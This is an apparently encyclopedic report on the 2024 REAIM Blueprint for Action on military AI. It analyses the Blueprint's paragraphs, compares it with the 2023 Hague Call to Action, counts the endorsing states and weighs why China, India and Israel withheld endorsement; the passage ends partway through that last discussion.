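# Endorsements of the 2024 REAIM Blueprint for Action on military AI

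## What did states endorse in Seoul, and how does it differ from the Hague text?

The REAIM Blueprint for Action is a non-binding international text on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). It is the outcome document of a summit that ended in Seoul on 10 September 2024. According to South Korea, the host, 61 states endorsed it. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits where governments meet companies, academics and civil society groups. The Blueprint has a short preamble and 20 numbered paragraphs, and it covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons. It builds on the Call to Action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023.

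### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the series. According to Harjani (2025), in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game*, they wanted a broader discussion than the one states had been having since 2016 about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Those talks run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. According to Just Security's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, delegates in The Hague could also discuss software that advises commanders, AI in connection with nuclear weapons, and how armed forces reorganise around the technology.

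South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. According to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), 1,952 people from 96 countries attended, including 38 ministerial-level officials. Spain hosted a third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, and Kenya will host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026).

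Before the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations with local partners: in Singapore (27 February 2024), Istanbul (23 May), Nairobi (6 June) and Santiago (14 June), and online for Europe and North America (30 May). Afina attended all five for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and reported on them in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). The four in-person meetings began with a day of forecasting exercises on cases such as a state buying surveillance AI from abroad. Officials then compared national policies, the difficulties of applying international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict) to military AI, and ideas for next steps. Afina found broad agreement on legal compliance, on the human role in accountability and on the need for capacity-building, meaning help for states that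 lack the expertise to manage the technology. The regions diverged on the "desired endgame". The Blueprint covers the points of agreement at some length but leaves the endgame open.

China, India and Pakistan took part in the Singapore round, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Just Security reports that a group of 35 countries, including China, then negotiated the Blueprint and agreed on it before the summit opened. Most delegations in Seoul could therefore only endorse or decline a finished text.

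### What an endorsement binds a state to

The Blueprint that states endorsed in Seoul is not legally binding. Lee's Reuters report from the summit, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, described the text as "legally non-binding", and *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the term "declarative document". An endorsement is a government's public statement of support and needs no ratification by a parliament. A Dutch government letter on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, refers to 61 countries "signing" the Blueprint, which suggests a treaty, but also describes the document as non-binding.

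A state that endorses the Blueprint makes a political commitment. Other governments, and its own legislators and press, can cite the text when they question its conduct. They have little to measure that conduct against, however, because the Blueprint sets no deadlines, requires no reporting and creates no body to check compliance. An endorsement also doesn't change existing law. The treaties and customary rules that already bind a country's armed forces apply to their use of AI, whether or not the country endorsed the Blueprint.

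### Peace and security: paragraphs 1 to 6

The first part of the text covers the effects of military AI on international stability (REAIM, 2024). Endorsers recognise possible benefits, including greater precision (which may help protect civilians), support for peacekeeping and better verification of arms control. They also recognise the risks of design flaws, biased data, deliberate misuse, an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict.

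Paragraph 4 singles out five uses that "deserve particular policy attention":

- weapons that incorporate AI
- decision-support systems for combat operations, such as software that proposes targets or courses of action to a commander
- cyber operations
- electronic warfare, for instance the jamming of radio and radar signals
- information operations

The drafters attached no restriction to any of the five uses and wrote only that the list "could include" them. The paragraph matters mainly for its scope, because four of the five uses need not involve an autonomous weapon. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) found a growing view among participants in Seoul that policy debate had focused on autonomous weapons for too long.

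Paragraph 5, on weapons of mass destruction, is the most novel part of the text. Endorsers first stress the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of these weapons to states or terrorist groups. They then call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used almost the same words about their own arsenals in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States included nuclear provisions in the February 2023 first draft of its declaration on military AI but removed them from the final version, as CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes. With the Blueprint, a much larger group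 of states endorsed the three powers' formula.

The three nuclear powers wrote that they "will maintain" human control over nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint's endorsers stress that maintaining it is crucial. The wording probably had to change, because most of the states at the summit have no nuclear weapons to control. The Blueprint also states that the paragraph is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, presumably for states that would not want to seem to accept nuclear arsenals by regulating them.

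The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch order to the information a leader relies on. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American missile, an incident that Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite as a warning about immature systems. On a natural reading, AI in a system of that kind falls under paragraph 5. But the paragraph covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides which those are. Su and colleagues found broad agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, but also found that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under that control. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found no governance framework devoted solely to AI and nuclear weapons, so the Blueprint's half-paragraph is still one of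 the few multilateral statements on the subject.

Paragraph 6 stresses the importance of security measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. It adds that these measures should not cut other countries off from the technology's civilian benefits.

### Implementation: paragraphs 7 to 12

Paragraph 7 has the strongest wording in the Blueprint. It says AI applications "must be developed, deployed and used in accordance with international law", and lists the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and international human rights law, "as applicable". Endorsing this committed states to little new, since they already have to obey the law that applies to them, but the paragraph adds a public denial that AI falls outside existing law. Paragraph 8 stresses the importance of national strategies, policies and, where appropriate, legislation.

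Paragraph 9 contains six principles, which the drafters describe as not exhaustive. In condensed form:

- (a) AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- (b) Their military use must comply with national and international law.
- (c) Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.
- (d) Safeguards should make the systems reliable and reduce malfunctions and bias.
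- (e) Appropriate human involvement must continue through development, deployment and use, with measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.
- (f) The relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what the systems produce.

Principle (c) is the clearest of these, because "never" allows no exceptions. Principles (d) and (e) together use "appropriate" three times, which lets each state set its own standard. A government that wants a person to approve every strike can endorse (e), and so can one that thinks it is enough for an officer to set the limits of an operation beforehand.

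In paragraph 11, endorsers encourage "effective legal review procedures", confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law in some or all circumstances. Harjani points out that few countries have the capacity for such reviews and that the Protocol does not specify how to conduct them. AI makes reviews harder because the same model may serve in many systems, whereas a missile is a distinct object that a lawyer can assess. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as exchanges of information, that lower the risk of one state misreading another's intentions. The Blueprint gives no examples of such measures for AI.

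Paragraph 12 states that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research, development, experimentation and innovation, and does not hamper them. This is worded as a fact but surely serves to reassure states with large military AI programmes. It is also in tension with paragraph 10, which lists rigorous testing and continuous monitoring among the possible measures. Rigorous testing slows development at least sometimes, and a government that wanted to resist it could cite paragraph 12.

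### Future governance: paragraphs 13 to 20

The last part covers future talks. Endorsers recognise a need for a common understanding of the technology, for discussions open to states at different stages of adoption, and for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach". They stress capacity-building in developing countries and acknowledge that data governance needs further discussion.

Paragraph 19 places REAIM alongside the expert group on autonomous weapons, the UN Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States' 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It also lists the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch government launched at the 2023 summit. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, acts as its secretariat.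 Under the paragraph, all these efforts should be "synergistic and complementary", without prejudice to talks elsewhere. A state can therefore endorse the Blueprint and keep its position on, say, a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

### What the verbs ask for

The Blueprint creates no legal duties, so its verbs are the best guide to how demanding each paragraph is. The preamble frames all 20 paragraphs as an invitation to "all stakeholders", from states to universities. Three paragraphs (10, 16 and 20) open with "commit". Of the rest, five open with "recognize", four with "stress", two each with "affirm" and "acknowledge", and one each with "underscore", "emphasize", "note" and "encourage".

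In paragraph 10, endorsers commit only "to engaging in further discussions and to promoting dialogue" on developing measures that include test and evaluation protocols, verification and validation, national oversight, training programmes, cyber security and accountability frameworks. Paragraph 20 commits them to continue global and regional dialogue, with "meaningful engagement with the youth". Paragraph 16, on stronger international cooperation in capacity-building, comes closest to a practical undertaking, but it specifies no sum of money or date.

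The Blueprint's undertakings are much weaker than those in the American Political Declaration, although neither text is legally binding. States that endorse the Declaration say they "will" implement ten measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI, and will release appropriate information about how they do so. One of the ten is that states "should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI lawful. South Korean officials told Lee that the Blueprint covers much of the same ground as the Declaration, which is true of the subjects but not of the strength of the undertakings.

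### The two texts side by side

The Call to Action, which REAIM issued in The Hague, has 25 paragraphs. The first 16 are mostly observations, and the last nine are requests to states, researchers and companies. The table compares the Call to Action with the Blueprint on eight subjects, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
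| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control "especially crucial" for actions critical to decisions on nuclear use (5) | New |
| Human control | Importance of human oversight, given people's limits of time and capacity (12) | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force (9e) | More specific on force; no reference to human limits |
| Accountability | "We will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable (6) | Humans remain responsible and accountable, with no transfer to machines (9c) | Firmer principle, weaker verb |
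| Legal review | No mention | Encouragement to develop effective procedures (11) | New |
| Testing | Warning of harm from adoption without sufficient testing (8) | Commitment to discuss test, verification and validation measures (10) | More detail; no warning |
| Data | Governance mechanisms "should be established and ensured" from early design on (10) | Need for further discussion of such mechanisms (17) | Softer |
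| Capacity-building | Invitation to states to share knowledge and build capacity (15, 18) | Commitment to strengthen international cooperation (15, 16) | Firmer |
| Future process | Commitment to continue a global dialogue (16, 17) | Commitment to continue global and regional dialogue alongside other forums (19, 20) | Mostly the same |

The Blueprint adds more to the Hague text than the table shows. It names international humanitarian law in the preamble and again in paragraph 7, while the Hague text refers to international law only in general terms. It also adds a list of particular military uses, a mention of weapons of mass destruction, confidence-building measures, and a call for personnel to be able to explain and trace a system's output.

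Much else carried over from the Hague text with light editing. Both texts state that military AI could better protect civilians but could also lead to escalation. Both support national strategies, exchanges of good practice and a process open to non-governmental groups, and neither calls for negotiations on binding rules.

Less attention has gone to where the Blueprint is weaker than the Hague text. In The Hague, states supported the view that data for military AI, including training data, need proper governance from the design phase. Eighteen months later, in Seoul, they agreed that data governance needed more discussion. Harjani counts it among the Blueprint's three most promising points for new norms, and the Blueprint does list more data topics than the Hague text, but its undertaking on data governance is weaker.

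In the Hague text, governments also acknowledged the limits of their knowledge more openly. They recognised that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the consequences of military AI, whereas the Blueprint refers only to "foreseeable and unforeseeable risks". Paragraph 8 of the Hague text described a dilemma in which adopting AI too late could bring a military disadvantage and adopting it too early could cause inadvertent harm. The Blueprint includes neither side of this dilemma and offers only the assurance to researchers in paragraph 12.

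A smaller change concerns users' trust in AI. Endorsers in The Hague wanted training on how far users should rely on AI, "to avoid an undesirable effect". Under Seoul's principle (f), personnel should be able to "trust" the output. This probably means justified trust, since the same sentence also covers explanation and tracing. But the Blueprint does not warn against excessive trust in automated advice, a well-known hazard that the American Political Declaration covers as automation bias.

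### Was Seoul more action-oriented?

Government representatives at the summit's ministerial roundtable described the Blueprint as more "action-oriented" than its predecessor. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the year before had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". As examples, he said the text set out what kind of risk assessments states should make, important conditions such as human control, and how states can take confidence-building measures.

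Of the three, the wording supports only human control, which is a condition in both paragraph 5 and principle (e) and is set out in more definite terms than in the Hague text. On risk assessment, the preamble contains a remark that risks "need to be identified, assessed and addressed", without specifying what kind of assessment is needed or who should do it. On confidence-building, endorsers encourage states to develop measures but don't specify how.

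The Seoul Blueprint is more specific than the Hague Call to Action about which uses of AI worry governments and which tools (legal review, testing protocols, oversight bodies) they regard as relevant. But the Call to Action was in some ways more direct in its requests. It invited states to develop national frameworks and work together on training, asked research institutes to propose practical solutions, and encouraged companies to share their policies on responsible use. The Blueprint drops most of that division of labour and addresses a single invitation to everyone.

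At the time, Carnegie Council judged the principles to be the "lowest common denominator" of what participants could accept, and if anything it read them generously. Its article described the Blueprint as affirming that military AI should undergo legal review, but endorsers only encourage the development of review procedures. In the same article, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR defended the mild wording, calling the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warning that many countries would not engage with a process that moved "too fast, too soon". That is a reasonable argument for a modest text, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the text was about action.

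South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, came closer to the wording than the roundtable had. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he described the Blueprint as a "collective answer to the Call to Action" and a foundation, and listed "translating principles into concrete actions" among the tasks ahead. Just Security reported that the organisers planned a further document for that purpose, a Plan for Action, for 2025.

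## Which states endorsed the Blueprint, which did not, and who changed position after The Hague?

South Korea put the number of endorsing states at 61 on the day the summit closed, but a complete list of their names does not appear to be public. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the outcome and the recap in HCSS (2024) both give only the total. The 2023 Call to Action has an official list, so a comparison of the two summits can draw on every endorser for 2023 but only about a quarter of them for 2024.

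### The endorsers that reports confirm

Reports confirm 16 of the states that endorsed the Blueprint:

- Europe: France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Brunei, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea
- North America: Canada, the United States
- Africa: Kenya

Daum News cited the foreign ministry of South Korea, the host, for nine of these names: all the European states above except Germany, plus Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States. Two days later Carnegie Council listed the same nine, qualified with "reportedly". Germany appears in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), Australia in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), and Canada in Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

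The Netherlands almost certainly endorsed the Blueprint too, although these reports don't name it. It co-founded the summit series and co-hosted the 2024 summit, and its defence minister defended the text in Seoul. Turkey and Chile may well have endorsed it, but the fact that they hosted regional consultations doesn't show that they did. Lists from other summits can't show who endorsed the Blueprint either, because governments decide on each text separately. For instance, the United States endorsed in 2023 and 2024 but is not among the 45 states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

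The 16 confirmed endorsers are also a poor sample of the 61. Journalists mostly named large or well-known states, so the lack of a confirmed endorser from Latin America or the Arab world is weak evidence that no state there endorsed the Blueprint. Palayer and Bruun (2025) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that the adopting countries spanned all continents, which implies at least one in South America. The Japan Times reported that most US allies endorsed the Blueprint.

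The count of endorsements is complete only for Southeast Asia. By January 2025, only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore had endorsed the Blueprint there, according to Harjani. Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia had not, even though Singapore had co-hosted the 2024 summit.

The confirmed endorsers don't all want the same rules. Palayer and Bruun describe a dispute in the 2024 talks on autonomous weapons about systems whose effects and behaviour nobody can explain or trace back to a responsible person. Pakistan argued that such weapons would breach international humanitarian law. The United States disagreed and warned against conflating legal compliance with the conduct needed to achieve it. Both governments could still endorse the Blueprint because, under its principle (f), personnel merely "should" be able to explain and trace what a system produces.

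### 60, 61 or 63 endorsers

Press totals for Seoul differ slightly from the official 61. Lee wrote of "about 60" countries in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, and The Japan Times gave exactly 60. Both figures could be roundings or early counts. In her first report that day, Lee had written that it was not yet clear how many states were endorsing.

Palayer and Bruun give a figure of 63, two more than South Korea's total. The Blueprint invites other states to join, so two governments may have done so after the summit, but Palayer and Bruun neither name them nor explain the difference. They also date the summit to 10–11 September, a day later than the host does, so they may also have miscounted. The safest figure is 61 at the close of the summit, with perhaps two later additions that nobody has publicly identified.

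### How many attending states declined

Of 96 countries, 61 endorsed the Blueprint, which leaves 35, but most reports put the number that declined at about 30. TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others in Seoul* gives "roughly 30 nations", and DW wrote that some 30 countries had sent a government representative but did not endorse. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported all three figures, 96, 61 and 30, which leaves five countries unaccounted for. The Japan Times reported that over a third of the 96 had refused, which fits 35 or 36 but not 30.

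The sources probably counted different things. Daum News' figure of 96 countries covers all participants, including academics and company staff as well as officials. Lee's first report gave the same 96 as the number of nations that had sent government representatives. The South Korean ministry counted government representatives from "over 90 states" at the ministerial roundtable. If the exact number was 91 or 92, subtracting 61 leaves 30 or 31, which is the figure in most press reports. No source confirms this explanation, but it fits the numbers better than a simple arithmetic mistake would.

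Both subtractions also assume that every endorsing state attended. Governments can endorse a text from their capitals, and each one that did so adds one to the number of attending states that declined. The published figures therefore support only a range of about 30 to 35 non-endorsing states, which means that roughly two in three attending states endorsed.

Only about half of the United Nations' 193 members attended the Seoul summit. Palayer and Bruun report that 144 countries sent representatives to a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria had hosted in Vienna in April 2024. Many governments with an interest in the subject were therefore not in Seoul, and their absence from the list of endorsers is not evidence of what they think of the Blueprint.

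### China, India, Israel and the question of Russia

China, India and Israel can be named with confidence as non-endorsing states. China helped negotiate the text, and Daum News reported that it sent a government delegation and took part in the ministerial dialogue on the last day. Palayer and Bruun report that India and Israel also attended and decided not to join, and The Japan Times likewise lists Israel among the participants that refused. Another 27 to 32 non-endorsing states have not been publicly named, so no one can reliably describe the regional pattern of non-endorsement. Among the known cases in Asia, Japan, South Korea and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, while their neighbours China and India did not.

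Reports conflict on whether Russia attended. The Japan Times lists it with China and Israel among the participating military powers that refused to back the text. DW reported that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Palayer and Bruun say the same, citing the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. These latter accounts may share a source, since DW drew on Reuters material, but they are more convincing because they give a specific reason for Russia's absence, while The Japan Times mentions Russia only in a list. Russia most likely did not attend, so it does not count as a non-endorsing state.

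China, India and Israel had the finished text and chose not to support it. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said of the states that stayed out that "we will never have the whole world on board". The organisers had excluded Russia before the summit began, however, so its absence from the list of endorsers is not evidence that it rejected the text.

### The 57 endorsers of the Call to Action

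For the 2023 summit, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list with 57 names, dated 16 February 2023:

- Europe (31): Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Moldova, Montenegro, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom
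- Turkey and the South Caucasus (4): Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Turkey
- Middle East and North Africa (8): Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia, Yemen
- Asia and the Pacific (7): Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea
- The Americas (5): Canada, Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador, the United States
- Sub-Saharan Africa (2): Rwanda, Zimbabwe

More than half of the states on the list were European, including every European Union member except Austria, Hungary and Ireland. Austria also sponsored the 2024 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, so absence from the list does not necessarily mean that a state opposes regulation. Support was low in Latin America and lower still in sub-Saharan Africa. Several large developing countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, were not on the list.

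Other counts for 2023 include "more than 50" in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), around 60 in Lee's report, and "more than 60" elsewhere. The first two are loose descriptions of 57. The third would require at least four endorsers that the Dutch government did not list, and without their names there is little reason to prefer it. Some accounts also include Russia among the endorsers of the Call to Action, but they are almost certainly wrong, because Russia is not on the Dutch list, which is the best evidence available.

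### Who changed position

Eleven of the 16 confirmed endorsers of the Blueprint had also endorsed the Call to Action: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table lists the states that changed position, then three prominent states that endorsed neither text.

| State | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint (2024) |
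|---|---|---|
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| Malaysia | Endorsed | Had not endorsed by January 2025 |
| Brunei | Not on the list | Endorsed |
| Kenya | Not on the list | Endorsed, as a co-host |
| Pakistan | Not on the list | Endorsed |
| Philippines | Not on the list | Endorsed |
| Ukraine | Not on the list | Endorsed |
| India | Not on the list | Attended, did not endorse |
| Israel | Not on the list | Attended, did not endorse |
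| Russia | Not on the list | Probably not invited |

China's change of position attracted nearly all the attention. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, notes that China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 Blueprint. Malaysia also endorsed the first document and not the second. This went largely unnoticed, and it appears only when the Dutch list is compared with Harjani's count for Southeast Asia. It is unclear whether Malaysia sent a delegation to Seoul, so it may have missed the summit rather than declined the text. Neither government withdrew from the Call to Action by not endorsing the Blueprint, since the two documents are separate.

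Ukraine, one of the newcomers, was at war and already introducing AI-enabled drones, which DW says delegates discussed at the Seoul summit. Kenya was not on the 2023 list but co-hosted the summit. According to Daum News, its defence minister announced there that Kenya would join the Netherlands and South Korea in leading the first UN resolution on responsible military AI.

The rise from 57 to 61 states, both reported in the press as "about 60", is the number of states that joined minus the number that left, so a small rise can hide larger changes in which states gave their support. The total would also rise by four if 20 states joined and 16 left. China and Malaysia are both missing from the second group, so at most 55 of the original 57 can be among the 61, and at least six of the 61 must be new. Reports identify only five newcomers, so there is at least one more, and every further departure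 would imply another.

It is not known how many other states endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint. Besides the 11 states that endorsed both and the two that did not endorse the Blueprint, 44 endorsers of the Call to Action have no publicly confirmed position on the Blueprint. Most of them are European, and it would be surprising if many had dropped out, since The Japan Times found that most American allies endorsed the Blueprint. The position of the eight Middle Eastern and North African states is much harder to guess.

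In Southeast Asia, for example, the number of endorsers rose from two at The Hague to three for the Blueprint. Only Singapore endorsed both times, so two states joined and one dropped out.

Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, four endorsed the Call to Action (China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) and four endorsed the Blueprint, with Pakistan in China's place. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint concerns human control over nuclear decisions, which was already the policy of the three Western nuclear powers. Pakistan was the only other nuclear-armed state to support that paragraph by endorsing the Blueprint. The Call to Action, which China had endorsed, contained nothing on nuclear weapons.

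## Why did China and other attending states withhold endorsement?

None of the states known to have withheld endorsement appears to have given a public reason. China, India and Israel have published official views on military AI since the Seoul summit, but without mentioning the Blueprint. Any explanation therefore rests on what these governments said and did elsewhere, or on analysts' guesses. The evidence is most specific for India, which has a recorded legal objection to a principle in paragraph 7. China probably objected more to who sets the rules, and where, than to the principles themselves.

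### What China said

On 11 September 2024, the day after the summit, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about China's participation. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao said China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" to present five principles: a prudent and responsible attitude, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. Mao added that other parties had received these well and that China would "remain open and constructive". The question was not about the Blueprint, and Mao did not mention it.

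Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general in the ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, carried Ma's remarks from the state news agency Xinhua. Ma wanted all countries, especially major powers, to respect each other's security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. Ma also encouraged risk assessment, staff training and "graded and specialized management", which presumably means stricter controls for riskier uses. Little of this conflicts with the Blueprint. Global Times complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's non-endorsement, but didn't deny or explain it.

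### The 2024 UN resolution

A UN vote two months later gives some indication of what the non-endorsing states would accept. In October 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, introduced a draft that became the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI, encouraged voluntary help for developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

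The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

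India and Israel state that they voted in favour. China was not among the eight states that opposed the draft or abstained in the First Committee, so it very probably voted in favour too, although about 20 UN members did not vote. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists none of the three as a sponsor.

This is indirect evidence because the resolution mainly started a consultation, so a government could support it and still object to particular paragraphs of the Blueprint. The UN Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), reproduces the views of 31 states, but these are also indirect evidence. Governments wrote them by April 2025, seven months after the Seoul summit, in answer to a general question about opportunities and challenges. They can show whether a state objects to a principle, but not why it declined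 to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul.

The submissions add Italy and Greece to the 16 endorsers that press reports identified. Italy stated that it had endorsed the Blueprint, and Greece stated that it had supported the outcome texts of both summits.

### India's objection to human rights law

CENJOWS's *AI in Warfare*, an article from an Indian defence think tank, describes India's approach as "wait and watch". This is one author's description, not a government statement, and the article wrongly lists China among the endorsers. It argues that waiting is a mistake and that India should help write the rules early, because India learned from nuclear agreements how hard it is to change rules that others have made.

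India gave a more precise objection in *India’s Explanations of Vote* (2024), a document from its Permanent Mission to the UN that explains why India voted for the UN resolution but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India holds that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and it rejects any obligations under human rights law in that setting, even where armed forces use AI. It repeated the objection in November 2025, when it voted for a follow-up resolution.

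Paragraph 7 of the Blueprint lists human rights law among the bodies of law that military AI must comply with. India had to endorse or decline the whole text in Seoul, whereas at the UN it could abstain on the paragraphs it disliked and support the rest. The Blueprint's qualifier, "as applicable", might have made the list acceptable to India. But India abstained at the UN even though the resolution had a similar qualifier, which applied each body of law only "to matters governed by it".

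Other states had similar doubts. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records 15 abstentions in the First Committee on operative paragraph 1, one of the two paragraphs. Only eight states opposed or abstained on the resolution as a whole, so at least seven of the 15, including India, were otherwise willing to let it pass. Some of the unnamed non-endorsing states may have had the same doubts about the Blueprint.

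But human rights law does not fully explain why India withheld endorsement. India also did not endorse the 2023 Call to Action, which referred to international law only in general terms. In its 2025 submission, India also asked that any rules cover uses of AI rather than the technology itself, respect national jurisdiction, and leave access to technology for development unrestricted. It supported human judgement and oversight, and said it was "committed to the responsible use of AI in the military domain".

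### Israel and states whose position is unclear

Israel has given no public reason, but it doesn't object to political commitments on military AI in general. By April 2025 it had endorsed the American Political Declaration, whose undertakings are stronger than the Blueprint's. Unlike the Blueprint, the Declaration has no nuclear provisions, which could matter to a state that has never confirmed having nuclear weapons. It is also led by the United States, Israel's main ally. In its submission, Israel mentions the American leadership but doesn't compare the Declaration with the Blueprint. It asks for a "professional and non-politicized" discussion that balances military necessity with humanitarian considerations.

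Israel's use of AI in Gaza was already controversial at the summit. Carnegie Council reported that Chinese representatives privately expressed concern about it in a breakout session. Israel may have expected critics to cite the Blueprint against it, though they could cite the Declaration in the same way. In 2025 Israel voted against the follow-up UN resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution provided for a three-day meeting of states on military AI, so Israel may be more willing to join an American-led process than a UN one.

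Several other states might seem to belong in this group, but it is not clear that any of them attended the summit and declined the text:

- **Indonesia** had not endorsed by January 2025, but its attendance in Seoul is unconfirmed. It co-sponsored the 2024 UN resolution. In its submission it supported human control over nuclear weapons and asked for an equal voice for all states.
- **Brazil** was one of the resolution's 22 original sponsors. Its position on the Blueprint is unknown.
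- **South Africa** neither sponsored the resolution nor appears among the 31 submissions, and its position on the Blueprint is unknown.
- **Saudi Arabia** abstained on the resolution in the First Committee. Its position on the Blueprint is unknown.
- **Egypt** argued in its submission for a single UN process, without stating whether it had endorsed the Blueprint.
- **El Salvador** listed its endorsement of the Call to Action in its submission but did not mention Seoul, so it probably did not endorse the Blueprint. It may not have attended.

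### The nuclear paragraph

Early coverage linked China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint to paragraph 5, on human control over nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported in a single sentence that China had not signed and that the text called for such control. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* tied the decision to an earlier White House disclosure that China had refused to make a commitment. Paragraph 5 is a reasonable explanation, because China had endorsed the earlier Call to Action, which did not mention nuclear weapons.

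But in November 2024, two months after the summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Harjani notes that they signed no formal agreement, but that their public statement still carries weight. China is therefore unlikely to have rejected the basic principle in September.

China could still have objected to the wording. The two leaders' statement concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons, while paragraph 5 also covers critical actions that inform or execute that decision. The paragraph's wording also came from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its 2025 submission, Japan urged the other nuclear-weapon states to follow the three countries' commitment. China may not have wanted to appear to be following them, though this is speculation.

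For India and Israel, the nuclear paragraph can be a partial explanation at most, since neither had endorsed the Hague text.

### Military freedom and rivalry with the United States

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China regards such multilateral efforts as attempts to "constrain and limit" its use of AI for military advantage. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also reported that observers suspected China wanted to integrate AI into its forces as fast as possible. It added that American restrictions on advanced chips had made China more cautious about frameworks that might hold it back.

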